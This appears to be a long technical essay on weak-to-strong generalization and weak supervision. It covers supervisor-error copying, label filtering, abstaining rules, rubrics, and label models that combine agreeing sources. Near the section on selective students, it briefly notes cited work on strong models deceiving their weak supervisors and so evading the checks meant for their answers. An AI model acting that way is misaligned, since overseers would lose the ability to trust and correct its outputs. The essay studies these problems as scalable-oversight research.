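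They also swapped the two models in simulations, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other. Each unit of misfit then corresponded to a unit of loss instead of gain. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the data for learning representations from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation than a two-layer one. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the quality of a model's representation, not its size alone, should determine which model counts as strong. This limits what we can learn from misfit about superhuman models. We can measure misfit without true labels, but to know whether it is a gain or a loss, we need either true labels or a good reason to trust the student's representation.

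*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the theorem to classification. Misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order of the two. The guarantee requires training with the student's and supervisor's probabilities in the reverse of the usual order. The student also has to be a weighted mixture of classifiers, because ordinary logistic classifiers don't form a convex set. The guarantee has an extra error term that shrinks as the mixture includes more classifiers, and about 100 were enough in the experiments.

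This version doesn't apply directly to a keyword rule's hard votes, because the reversed divergence is infinite if the rule gives "negative" a probability of zero and the student gives it even 1%. Probabilities from a label model, such as the 0.80 for the first invented review, avoid the problem.

### How much language models copy

Burns and colleagues measured copying as agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student's agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. With plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students were repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings, students trained with this loss matched the true labels more often than they matched their supervisor.

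Students can also copy their supervisors more as training goes on. On reward modeling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires true labels.

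Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of other pretrained models, at least when finetuning data are limited. If so, weak-to-strong training succeeds partly because a small model's mistakes are hard to imitate.

The team tested this by making imitation easier. In one experiment on science questions, they trained each supervisor on only the first part of a list of features from a mid-sized model. The students had those features and more, so they could reproduce their supervisor exactly, and they hardly improved on it. The team then flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisors' labels. Students trained on these flipped labels were much more accurate than the labels,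 since random errors have no pattern to copy.

Another experiment added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor had labeled the answer as correct. The student could then fit the weak labels by reading one word. Average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Burns and colleagues state two limitations of their setup, and these results support the first, that human mistakes may be easier for future models to predict than a small model's mistakes are for today's students. A superhuman model trained on human judgments might then learn to predict those judgments instead of using its own better knowledge, in which case today's experiments would be too optimistic.

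The November 2025 LessWrong post *weak to strong generalization* predicts that copying will return as the capability gap and the amount of weakly labeled data grow, because a strong enough student will eventually be able to model the supervisor itself. The post compares this to emulating an old game console, which takes a far more powerful computer than the original console. A student only somewhat stronger than its supervisor might therefore be unable to imitate it.

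Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend over seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The post contains no experiments, so it is unknown where the trend might reverse. According to the post, imitation should also be easier if the student's pretraining data include text from the weak model. This may increasingly be a problem for experiments that use small language models as supervisors, because a growing share of online text comes from language models.

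### Rules are easy to copy

A keyword rule resembles the added sentence in the OpenAI experiment because in both cases one word in the input determines the label. Experiments with rules may therefore be a harsher test of copying than experiments with small models. This is an inference, since none of the studies discussed here compares how readily the same student copies both kinds of supervisor.

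The test is harsher for some students than for others. A fully finetuned language model can learn to detect "horrible" directly, while a linear classifier on sentence embeddings has only indirect evidence of the word. Even so, Lang and colleagues' figures for covered movie reviews imply that their linear classifier repeated roughly 14% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and 59% on positive ones. These estimates are rough because each figure comes from the worst of five runs, and the worst run may differ between figures. The added sentence is also an extreme case, because it has no other connection to the right answer. "Horrible" is usually a sign of a bad review, so a student may use it as one piece of evidence among many.

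If the inference is right, a method that stops students from copying keyword rules has passed a fairly demanding test. It could still fail on human errors, which may be easy to copy because they are familiar from pretraining rather than because they are simple. An experiment could come closer to the human case by including many of the supervisor's answers in the student's pretraining data and testing whether the student then copies the supervisor more.

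### Tasks the student has already seen

The second limitation is that the student models in Burns et al. had already been trained on human text about many of the tasks, probably including science questions much like those in the test data. Weak labels may therefore only need to elicit abilities the student had already learned from human examples. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human text, and it may be harder to elicit.

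Popular rule benchmarks share this problem. The web is full of film and restaurant reviews, many with star ratings, so a model like RoBERTa has probably learned much about sentiment before it is trained on any pseudolabels. High PGRs on IMDb and Yelp may partly reflect that familiarity. This problem affects specialist tasks such as ChemProt and CDR less, and the students did much worse on them. Those results fit the idea that familiarity matters, but the datasets also differ in the quality of their rules and, for ChemProt, the number of classes.

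An experiment with images provides some evidence that weak supervision can also work without such exposure. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 ImageNet images. The students were linear classifiers on top of two networks that had learned from unlabeled images through a method called DINO. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The student with the weaker network reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 4.1/7.1 = 0.58. The student with the more capable network reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 7.6/18.3 = 0.42.

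Neither student was pretrained on labeled images, so earlier exposure to labels cannot explain the gain. This evidence is only partial, because ImageNet categories are mostly things that people can see and name, such as dog breeds, and pictures within a category look alike in ways that a network can discover by itself. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for abilities that no person has. It also does not remove the first limitation, because AlexNet's mistakes are no more like human mistakes than a small language model's are.

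### How much pretraining the student needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a weak-to-strong experiment on checkpoints of the same student, which are copies saved at different points in its pretraining. The experiment used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, with models of about 1 billion parameters as supervisors. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses is more helpful or more harmless. Each dataset was split into 4,000 examples for training on true labels, 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

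The earliest checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors. For Pythia, this was true of roughly the first 15, which cover less than 3% of training because its developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and eventually leveled off, though it fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. On this task, students needed only a small part of their pretraining to outperform their supervisors.

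The team also trained linear classifiers on each checkpoint's internal activations, using true labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the accuracy of these classifiers explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. It predicted weak-to-strong accuracy better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. Part of this correlation may come from the experimental setup, because the weak-to-strong students were also linear layers on top of the frozen checkpoints.

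Burns and colleagues found a related effect in larger models. A linear classifier trained with true labels averaged 72% on a subset of their language tasks, and 78% when they first finetuned the model on weak labels. Finetuning on true labels gave 82%. Finetuning on weak labels had thus made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations.

Yao and colleagues' theory offers one explanation of why early checkpoints fail. In the theory, a model is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the right answer depends on how far an example lies along the true direction. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the true one, so on sufficiently hard tasks the student makes no progress even with true labels. Its ceiling is therefore below the supervisor's performance, and it fails because it can't learn the task rather than because it copies the supervisor.

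In this theory, pretraining finds a direction in which the data vary a lot, which helps if that direction is close to the true one. In simulations, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the true direction. Students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never overtook the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or 0.9 quickly did. With much longer training, they slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's error.

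Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential to weak-to-strong generalization in language models, but they acknowledge theoretical settings that don't need it. On Shin and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a logistic regression student with no pretraining outperformed its supervisor because it had 20 additional features. An end model can be strong in the same way if it has information that its rules lack. When that information is hard to use, as in most text, pretraining probably matters for end models too. On WRENCH's disease-name task, a network trained from scratch did much worse than the rules, while BERT nearly matched them.

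### A student with no advantage

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) showed that a student can outperform its supervisor even when the two have the same features, capacity and training procedure. Both are linear regressions. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns only from the supervisor's predictions on new inputs. If several solutions fit the data, each model takes the one with the smallest weights.

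The student's advantage comes from having few pseudolabels. Suppose the true value of an example equals its first feature, so the correct weights are (1, 0), but noise has led the supervisor to learn (1, 0.5). The first feature usually varies about ten times as much as the second. For an example with features (10, 1), the supervisor predicts 10.5. The student learns the smallest weights that fit this single pseudolabel, about (1.04, 0.10), which removes most of the supervisor's error. If the student also had a pseudolabel for an example in another direction, only the supervisor's weights would fit both, and the student would copy the supervisor exactly.

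A single pseudolabel can also make the student much worse than its supervisor. If the example had features (1, 1), the student would learn (0.75, 0.75). The student therefore needs enough pseudolabels to learn the signal reliably but too few to determine all its weights. It also needs some features to vary more than others, because otherwise having few pseudolabels would weaken signal and error equally.

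Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated how many pseudolabels the student can train on and still outperform its supervisor, including the minimum it needs, and checked the results against 1,000 simulated runs per setting. The simulations used 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 labeled examples. In one setting, the student began to outperform the supervisor at about 17 pseudolabels (the prediction was 15), and its advantage disappeared as the number approached 400. With noisier true labels, the student outperformed the supervisor throughout the range. When the variation was more concentrated in a few features, the student needed at least about 38 pseudolabels to outperform the supervisor.

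The result changes if each model has its own random set of features. The student then needs more features than its supervisor to improve on it, but this is not sufficient. With 400 underlying variables (20 of them relevant), 16 random features for the supervisor and 320 for the student, the formulas predict improvement between about 45 and 143 pseudolabels and again above about 650. In the upper range, the student's limited number of features keeps it from copying the supervisor completely, so additional pseudolabels only reduce noise.

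These are linear models, and a keyword rule's errors are systematic rather than the result of noisy training labels, so the numbers don't carry over to programmatic weak supervision, but the question of how many weak labels to use does. Rules can label as much text as a team can collect, and Ratner and colleagues' original theory favors using all of it. But if the end model can represent the rules, more pseudolabels may only make it copy them more exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which students lost their advantage after training on too many of a weaker model's labels. As a remedy, the LessWrong post proposes giving each additional weak label less influence, so that their total influence stays bounded however many there are.

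## Rules that abstain and supervisors that always answer

Training on fewer weak labels can keep a student from copying its supervisor, but it matters which labels are left out. Whoever writes a labeling function also decides which examples it applies to, which settles part of this in advance. In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the small model labels every example, so researchers have had to find other ways to separate its good labels from its bad ones. The most successful methods need some true labels.

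### What an abstention records

Someone who writes a rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive also decides that it will not label reviews without that word. If they don't know how to judge those other reviews by keyword, their ignorance leads to missing labels in the training set rather than wrong ones.

Abstaining only protects against gaps that the rule's author foresaw. The movie rule still mislabels the review with the horrible aunt, because it applies to any review containing "horrible". It also abstains on many reviews that its author could judge at a glance, because it abstains whenever the trigger word is missing, which is only loosely related to how hard the review is to label.

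Suppose a rule labels 400 of 1,000 reviews and abstains on the rest. Half of the 1,000 reviews are positive, as are half of the 400 it labels, and 90% of its labels are correct. Suppose also that 100 of the negative reviews contain the phrase "dull script" and that the rule labels 40 of these, again with 90% accuracy. The table shows the effect of abstention by comparing this rule with two versions that have to label every review.

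| | Abstains | Flips a coin | Answers "positive" by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels | 360 (90%) | about 660 (66%) | 660 (66%) |
| "Dull script" reviews with a negative label | 36 of 40 | about 66 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

Coin flips mostly dilute the evidence. Among the covered "dull script" reviews, negative labels outnumber positive ones by 32. The 60 coin flips typically shift that surplus by about 8 in either direction, so a student can still learn that the phrase signals a negative review. If only 10 reviews contained the phrase, the surplus would be about 3 and the typical shift more than 2, so guessing makes rare patterns the hardest to learn.

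The default answer is much worse, even though just as many labels are correct. Of the 100 "dull script" reviews, 64 now have a positive label, so training pushes the student to associate a dull script with a positive review. The supervisor mislabels 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 64% of all negative reviews, above the limit of one half that expansion theory sets for every class. PGR would not distinguish the two supervisors, since both score 66%. A program that must always answer needs some default, so the last column is more realistic.

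Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, ran a comparison of this kind on real data. Their system, EXPONA, generates keyword rules and small classifiers, and each classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. They trained the same end model with and without this option:

| Dataset | End model's F1 without abstention | End model's F1 with abstention |
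|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| AG News | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Finance | 59.6 | 61.7 |

At least one function voted on every example in both conditions, so the end models had the same number of labels to learn from. The gain came from better labels, because when a function with low confidence abstained, the others determined the label. The result is therefore less relevant to a single supervisor, since no other supervisor can label the examples it skips. Setting the thresholds also used true labels, though only 18 for the YouTube comments and 87 for Finance.

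A pipeline can also abstain after combining the votes. The label model gave the third invented review a 0.31 probability of being positive, so a project that required at least 75% confidence in either class would leave it unlabeled. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) finds that errors become rarer as this kind of threshold rises. The label model calculated 0.31 by assuming that the two rules err independently. The paper's method calculates a range for each probability without assuming anything about how the labeling functions behave, but the ranges are wide when there are few functions or few similar examples. With only two rules, the range might be too wide to help decide whether to keep the label.

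### A supervisor without that option

In the OpenAI experiments, the weak labels were probabilities, so an unsure supervisor could output 0.5. This differs from abstaining, which would leave the example unlabeled and add nothing to the student's training loss. With a label of 0.5, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the student also outputs 0.5. A student that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 1.52, so the label penalizes it for giving the right answer a higher probability than the supervisor did.

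Burns and colleagues ran one set of experiments in which they trained models on true labels for easy examples only, as if a supervisor had answered exactly where it was reliable and abstained elsewhere. Their chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them. Finetuning on easy puzzles improved average accuracy, often including accuracy on puzzles much harder than those in training. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, the models did about as well as they had without finetuning, or slightly worse.

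For language tasks, the team defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, even when the number of training examples stayed the same and every label was correct. In another test, GPT-4 rated the difficulty, and students trained on only the easiest 30% or 50% of examples did very well. So even if a supervisor abstained perfectly, the student would still have to work some things out for itself. How much depends on the task and on what makes an example hard.

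### Confidence thresholds

The obvious way to make a small model abstain is to discard the labels it is least confident about. Burns and colleagues kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Poor confidence estimates probably don't explain this, because the labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence were right.

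A model can be well calibrated and still make systematic errors. Suppose a small model labels 1,000 reviews. It is 95% confident about 700 of them and right on 665, and 60% confident about the other 300 and right on 180, so it is perfectly calibrated at both levels. But its 35 mistakes among the 700 are all on sarcastic reviews, and it gets every sarcastic review wrong.

A threshold of 90% removes those 300 labels and raises accuracy from 84.5% to 95%. It also keeps all 35 sarcastic reviews, which now make up 5% of the training set instead of 3.5%. A student that can recognize sarcasm can fit their wrong labels by learning to misclassify sarcastic reviews, and the training set contains no correctly labeled ones to counter this. The threshold therefore removes scattered mistakes, which the student might have averaged out anyway, and keeps the mistakes the student is likely to copy.

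Asking the supervisor a question several times has the same weakness. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) reword each question, or reorder its answer choices, and measure how much the supervisor's answers vary using entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. In one example, the supervisor gives five answers to a math question: 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The entropy is 1.05, so the question is a candidate for removal. If the supervisor had answered 5% all five times, the entropy would be zero and the question would pass the filter, whether or not 5% was right.

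Guo and Yang kept the more consistent half of the questions. With training sets of equal size, filtering matched or beat plain finetuning in 15 of 16 combinations of models and datasets. The gains were between 8 and 20 points on a dataset of everyday moral judgments, but students trained without filtering had fallen well below their supervisors there. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the largest gain was 2.3 points.

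Comparing a label with those of similar examples can catch some confident mistakes. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), by the researchers who later developed expansion theory, applied this idea to rules. It used the cut statistic to find examples whose pseudolabels agree with those of their neighbors in a pretrained representation, and trained only on these. Accuracy rose by up to 19 points, and the researchers found the usual practice of training on every pseudolabel "nearly always suboptimal".

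The review with the horrible aunt might fail this test, because reviews of other lovely comedies mostly have positive labels. The sarcastic reviews would pass it if their nearest neighbors were other sarcastic reviews, all with the same wrong label.

### Predicting which labels are right

A model's activations may contain signs of an error that its stated confidence does not. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate whether each label is correct from the activations of the supervisor's last layer at the final token of its answer. For the question-answering experiments, they trained this network on MMLU, used it to score labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks, and trained the student on the highest-scoring labels.

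The table shows the average accuracy of OLMo2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, after training on labels from the 1-billion-parameter version. That supervisor scored 43.1%. All the trained students learned from the same number of examples.

| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no finetuning) | 73.8% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1% |
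| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7% |
| Weak labels with the highest confidence after five worked examples in the prompt | 77.9% |
| Weak labels that an outside reward model scores highest | 78.4% |
| Weak labels that the trained network scores highest | 80.9% |
| True labels | 81.2% |

Confidence filtering gained less than half a point over random selection, while the trained filter gained more than six. The trained filter fell 0.3 points short of true labels, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). Across the eight students in this part of the study, the trained filter was significantly worse than true labels for two, significantly better for one and not significantly different for five.

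About four fifths of the improvement over random weak labels comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA. Random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy there from 65.4% to 54.2%, while filtered ones raised it to 78.8%. The filter was also suspiciously good on this benchmark. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 1.000 on OpenBookQA and above 0.99 on the two ARC science benchmarks, compared with 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA.

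Overlapping data could explain this pattern. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about 100,000 labeled MMLU examples. MMLU comes with a training file of that size, which collects questions from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the team used this file unchanged, the network learned from the true answers to some of the questions whose labels it later scored. In that case, the results on SciQ and SocialIQA are more reliable. Averaged over these two datasets, the student scored 78.9% with random weak labels, 80.3% with filtered ones and 80.5% with true labels, so the filter still closed 1.4 points of a small, 1.6-point gap.

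On chess puzzles, training on filtered labels sometimes worked better than training on true ones. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as supervisor, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% of the test puzzles after training on random weak labels, 44.1% with filtered labels and 39.9% with true ones. The filter also changes which puzzles the student sees, favoring easier ones. When the team kept the filter's choice of puzzles but replaced their labels with the true ones, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the filtered labels' advantage over true-label training came from the choice of puzzles. The result did not hold for the OLMo2 models, where the 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true ones.

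The filter must be trained on true labels from a source that resembles the target. Its average AUC on the five question-answering benchmarks was 0.92 after training on MMLU but 0.56 after training on chess puzzles (chance is 0.5). The team also used true labels from the target benchmarks to decide how many examples to keep, though not which ones. They counted the supervisor's correct labels and kept that many examples, up to 2,000.

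For human supervisors, the related source would have to be work that people can check, and a network trained on it would have to recognize people's mistakes on work they cannot check. Nobody knows whether that change is more like moving from MMLU to SciQ or from chess to multiple choice. The method would also need a substitute for the supervisor's activations, which a person cannot provide.

### Letting the student decide

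The student can also decide when to ignore a weak label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. (This is Hao Lang, not the Lang of the expansion theory.) If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

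The method beat both plain finetuning and OpenAI's confidence loss on all three datasets with GPT-2 as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student. It also beat both on all three with the stronger Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, though its margin over the confidence loss on BoolQ fell from 6.4 points to 0.9.

| Dataset (supervisor) | Supervisor | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
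| SciQ (GPT-2) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (GPT-2) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (GPT-2) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| SciQ (Qwen-1.8B) | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (Qwen-1.8B) | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (Qwen-1.8B) | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

These comparisons give the selective method an advantage because it also uses true labels. The student learns to recognize when it knows an answer by attempting questions from another dataset, ARC, and having its answers checked against the true labels. Plain finetuning and the confidence loss don't use these labels. A fairer comparison is with another student that Lang, Huang and Li trained to predict its own correctness on ARC but that always used the weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the selective method beat this student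 by 0.6 points on SciQ, 0.8 on BoolQ and 1.6 on CosmosQA. Deciding when to ignore the supervisor seems to help, but less than the main results suggest.

The student's self-assessment also transfers unevenly. After training on ARC, it separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Training on GSM8K itself gave 0.69, so self-assessment could be learned on these problems to some extent, but it did not transfer from ARC.

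With a superhuman student, this method carries a risk that filtering the supervisor's labels does not, because it uses the student's own answers as training labels when the student reports being sure. If supervision is meant to check those answers, the student's confidence is not independent evidence that they are right. Lang, Huang and Li acknowledge a version of this problem, citing work on strong models that deceive their weak supervisors and warning that the self-assessment may not be robust to such deception.

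### Rules that people can read

People can trace a hand-written rule's mistakes to its text and correct them there. Lam and colleagues describe a Yelp review that complains that a business is no longer open to the public, although its website and storefront suggest otherwise. The keyword functions from an earlier system all abstained on it because it contained none of their phrases. A typical function searches for phrases such as "terrible" and "rude staff". Someone can fix such a function by adding a phrase and running it again.

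Language models now write labeling functions too. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) used OpenAI's Codex to write them as short programs for six WRENCH datasets. The programs can be stored, edited and reused like hand-written ones. The table gives per-function averages for the simplest of five prompt types.

| Dataset | Coverage, hand-written | Coverage, Codex | Accuracy, hand-written | Accuracy, Codex |
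|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 24% | 89% | 70% | 60% |
| Yelp | 18% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| YouTube | 17% | 59% | 83% | 65% |
| SMS | 0.7% | 82% | 97% | 90% |
| Spouse | 4% | 100% | 59% | 81% |
| AG News | 10% | 31% | 82% | 57% |

Codex's functions abstain far less often than hand-written rules and, on four of the six datasets, are clearly less accurate. Their high accuracy on Spouse, where the task is to find married couples in news text, may mean little, since most pairs of people aren't married and a function can do well by answering no. The functions are just as readable as hand-written rules, but they lack much of the selectiveness that made those rules useful, since nobody with knowledge of the task decided where they should apply.

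Huang and colleagues also tested whether filling in abstentions helps, by using Codex's functions to label only the examples that the hand-written rules had left unlabeled. Coverage rose to 100%, but the end model's score, averaged over five label models, improved in only 10 of the 30 combinations of dataset and prompt type. It never improved on YouTube or AG News, and on AG News it fell from 82.4% to between 71.1% and 80.4%, which suggests that poor labels can be worse for an end model than no labels.

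Codex is an old model, and better models write better rules. When Lam and colleagues varied the language model that writes EXPONA's keyword rules on IMDb, the end model's F1 rose from 71.7 with the small Gemma3-4B to 75.6 with GPT-5. But some of EXPONA's gains over earlier systems come from its other functions, which are trained classifiers that people cannot read or edit as they can keyword rules.

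### Whether rubrics and constitutions are rules

One could object that this has no counterpart in the supervision of superhuman models. People cannot write a keyword rule for a task that is beyond them, and a person's judgment of a complicated answer looks more like a small model's prediction than like a search for the word "horrible".

People can write some rules for judging the outputs of chat models. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) uses simple functions that compare two responses on features such as length and vote for the one people probably preferred. The functions abstain when the responses are tied on the feature or when its value passes a cutoff. On a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, the length function voted on 88.5% of pairs and was right on 52.4% of those, barely better than chance. On another dataset, the same function was right almost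 70% of the time. The rules that are easy to write capture little of what makes an answer good, and how much they capture varies between datasets.

People can also decline to judge. A reviewer might refuse to assess any code that implements encryption. This works much like a keyword rule, because the reviewer fixes the scope in advance and anyone can check whether a file falls within it. More often, a reviewer would decline when a case feels too difficult. This works like a confidence threshold and fails in the same way, because someone who confidently misreads a subtle argument will not abstain. Guo and Yang suggest that their consistency check would also work on human annotators, but a person who misunderstands an argument may misunderstand every rewording of it.

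Rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer, come closer to rules. Suppose a rubric for a program awards one point if the code passes a set of tests and another if it does what the user intended. A computer can check the tests, so the first criterion is an ordinary labeling function. The second needs someone to judge whether the code matches the user's intentions, which Burns and colleagues say people could not do reliably for a million lines of complicated code.

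A rubric can also hide what its writers don't know. If they include only the criteria they know how to check, a program can get full marks despite a flaw that none of them covers. The training set then contains a wrong label where a keyword rule would have left a blank. Reviewers could avoid this by marking the criteria they can't judge and withholding the total score, but they would need to know that those criteria matter.

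In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a constitution, which is a list of written principles for model behavior, and produces preference labels that would otherwise come from people. The principles are as easy to read and edit as a keyword rule, but the labels are harder to trace, because a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" applies to every pair of answers and leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. A wrong label may come from the wording or from the model's interpretation of it, and you can't tell which by reading the principle. Burns and colleagues also point out that the method begins with training on human preferences, so it still depends on human judgment.

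The objection therefore holds for most, but not all, of what people would want to supervise. Criteria that a program can check and limits that reviewers set in advance behave like labeling functions, so findings about abstaining rules should apply to them fairly directly. When a model has to interpret the text of a constitution, it produces labels much as the small model in the OpenAI experiment does, answering every time and making mistakes that can't be described briefly.

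## Combining several sources of labels

When a single source labels every example, its labels alone don't show where it is wrong. With several sources, whenever two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A label model uses these disagreements to estimate how accurate each source is without true labels. The estimate depends on an assumption about which sources make mistakes together. People can often check this assumption when the sources are written rules, but it is mostly a guess when they are language models or human judges.

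### Accuracy from agreement

In a simple example, three sources label every review as positive (+1) or negative (−1) and are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The two classes are equally common, each source is equally accurate on both, and the sources err independently among reviews of the same true sentiment. A source's correlation with the truth is then the share of reviews it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so the three correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

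Measuring these correlations requires true labels, but we can count how often two sources agree without them. The first two sources give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Their agreement, defined as the share of matching labels minus the share of differing ones, is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. This equals the product of their correlations, 0.6 × 0.4, and the same rule holds for every pair. Multiplying two sources' labels gives the same result as first multiplying each by the true label, because the true label squared is always 1. Independence then makes the average of the product equal to the product of the averages.

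If *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the unknown correlations, the three agreements give three equations:

*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.24, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.12, *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.08.

Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves the square of one unknown:

- *a*₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so *a*₁ = 0.6
- *a*₂² = 0.24 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.16, so *a*₂ = 0.4
- *a*₃² = 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.04, so *a*₃ = 0.2

Three negative values would fit equally well, so the label model also has to assume that the sources are better than chance on average.

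Fu and colleagues built their label model on these equations. With more than three sources, the model solves the equations for every suitable group of three and takes the mean or median of the results. It was on average 170 times faster than earlier label models, which also rely on the pattern of agreement among the sources but adjust their estimates step by step until the observed votes become as likely as possible.

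The estimates can be noisy when the sources are weak. With 1,000 reviews, each agreement has a standard error of about 0.03. If the smallest agreement came out at 0.05 or 0.11 instead of 0.08, the first source's estimated accuracy would be 88% or 76%. With 100,000 reviews, a typical error would change that estimate by less than a percentage point. Unlabeled reviews are usually plentiful, so this problem is manageable.

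### When two sources share a mistake

More data does not help if the independence assumption is wrong. Suppose sources 1 and 2 both misread reviews that quote other critics. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they are wrong together on 12.5% of reviews instead of 6%, which raises their agreement from 0.24 to 0.5. Source 3 errs independently of both, so its agreement with each of them stays the same. The label model then calculates *a*₁² = 0.5 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.75, so *a*₁ is 0.87 and source 1 appears to be right 93% of the time.

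| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Source 2 | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| Source 3 | 60% | 60% | 57% |

Because two sources share a mistake, the label model rates them as more accurate and the independent source as less accurate. The shared mistake also makes the label model overconfident. When sources 1 and 2 label a review positive and source 3 labels it negative, the label model gives "positive" a probability of 97.5%, while the true probability is 77%.

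With three sources, we could not detect the problem from the data, because three equations can fit three unknowns exactly. A fourth source might make it detectable. Suppose source 4 is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others. Its agreements with sources 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. We can now estimate source 1's accuracy from three groups of sources. The two groups that include source 2 give 93%, while the group with sources 3 and 4 gives 80%.

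This conflict shows that some errors are dependent, but not which ones. The same votes could arise if sources 1 and 2 were independent and sources 3 and 4 shared a mistake instead.

| | Accuracy if 1 and 2 share a mistake | Accuracy if 3 and 4 share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Source 2 | 70% | 79% |
| Source 3 | 60% | 57% |
| Source 4 | 75% | 67% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every possible combination of four votes, so they can't be distinguished using unlabeled data, however much there is. Someone who knew that sources 1 and 2 search for the same phrase could tell which explanation is correct. In Fu and colleagues' method, the user states which sources depend on each other, and the label model skips the groups that contain a dependent pair. Here, only the group that gives 80% remains. Without this information, the method would use the median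 of all three estimates, which is 93%.

The error can be much larger than 13 points. In the paper on Snorkel, Ratner and colleagues describe ten labeling functions, five of which are identical and 50% accurate. The other five are 99% accurate and make independent errors. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate.

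### What people know about their rules

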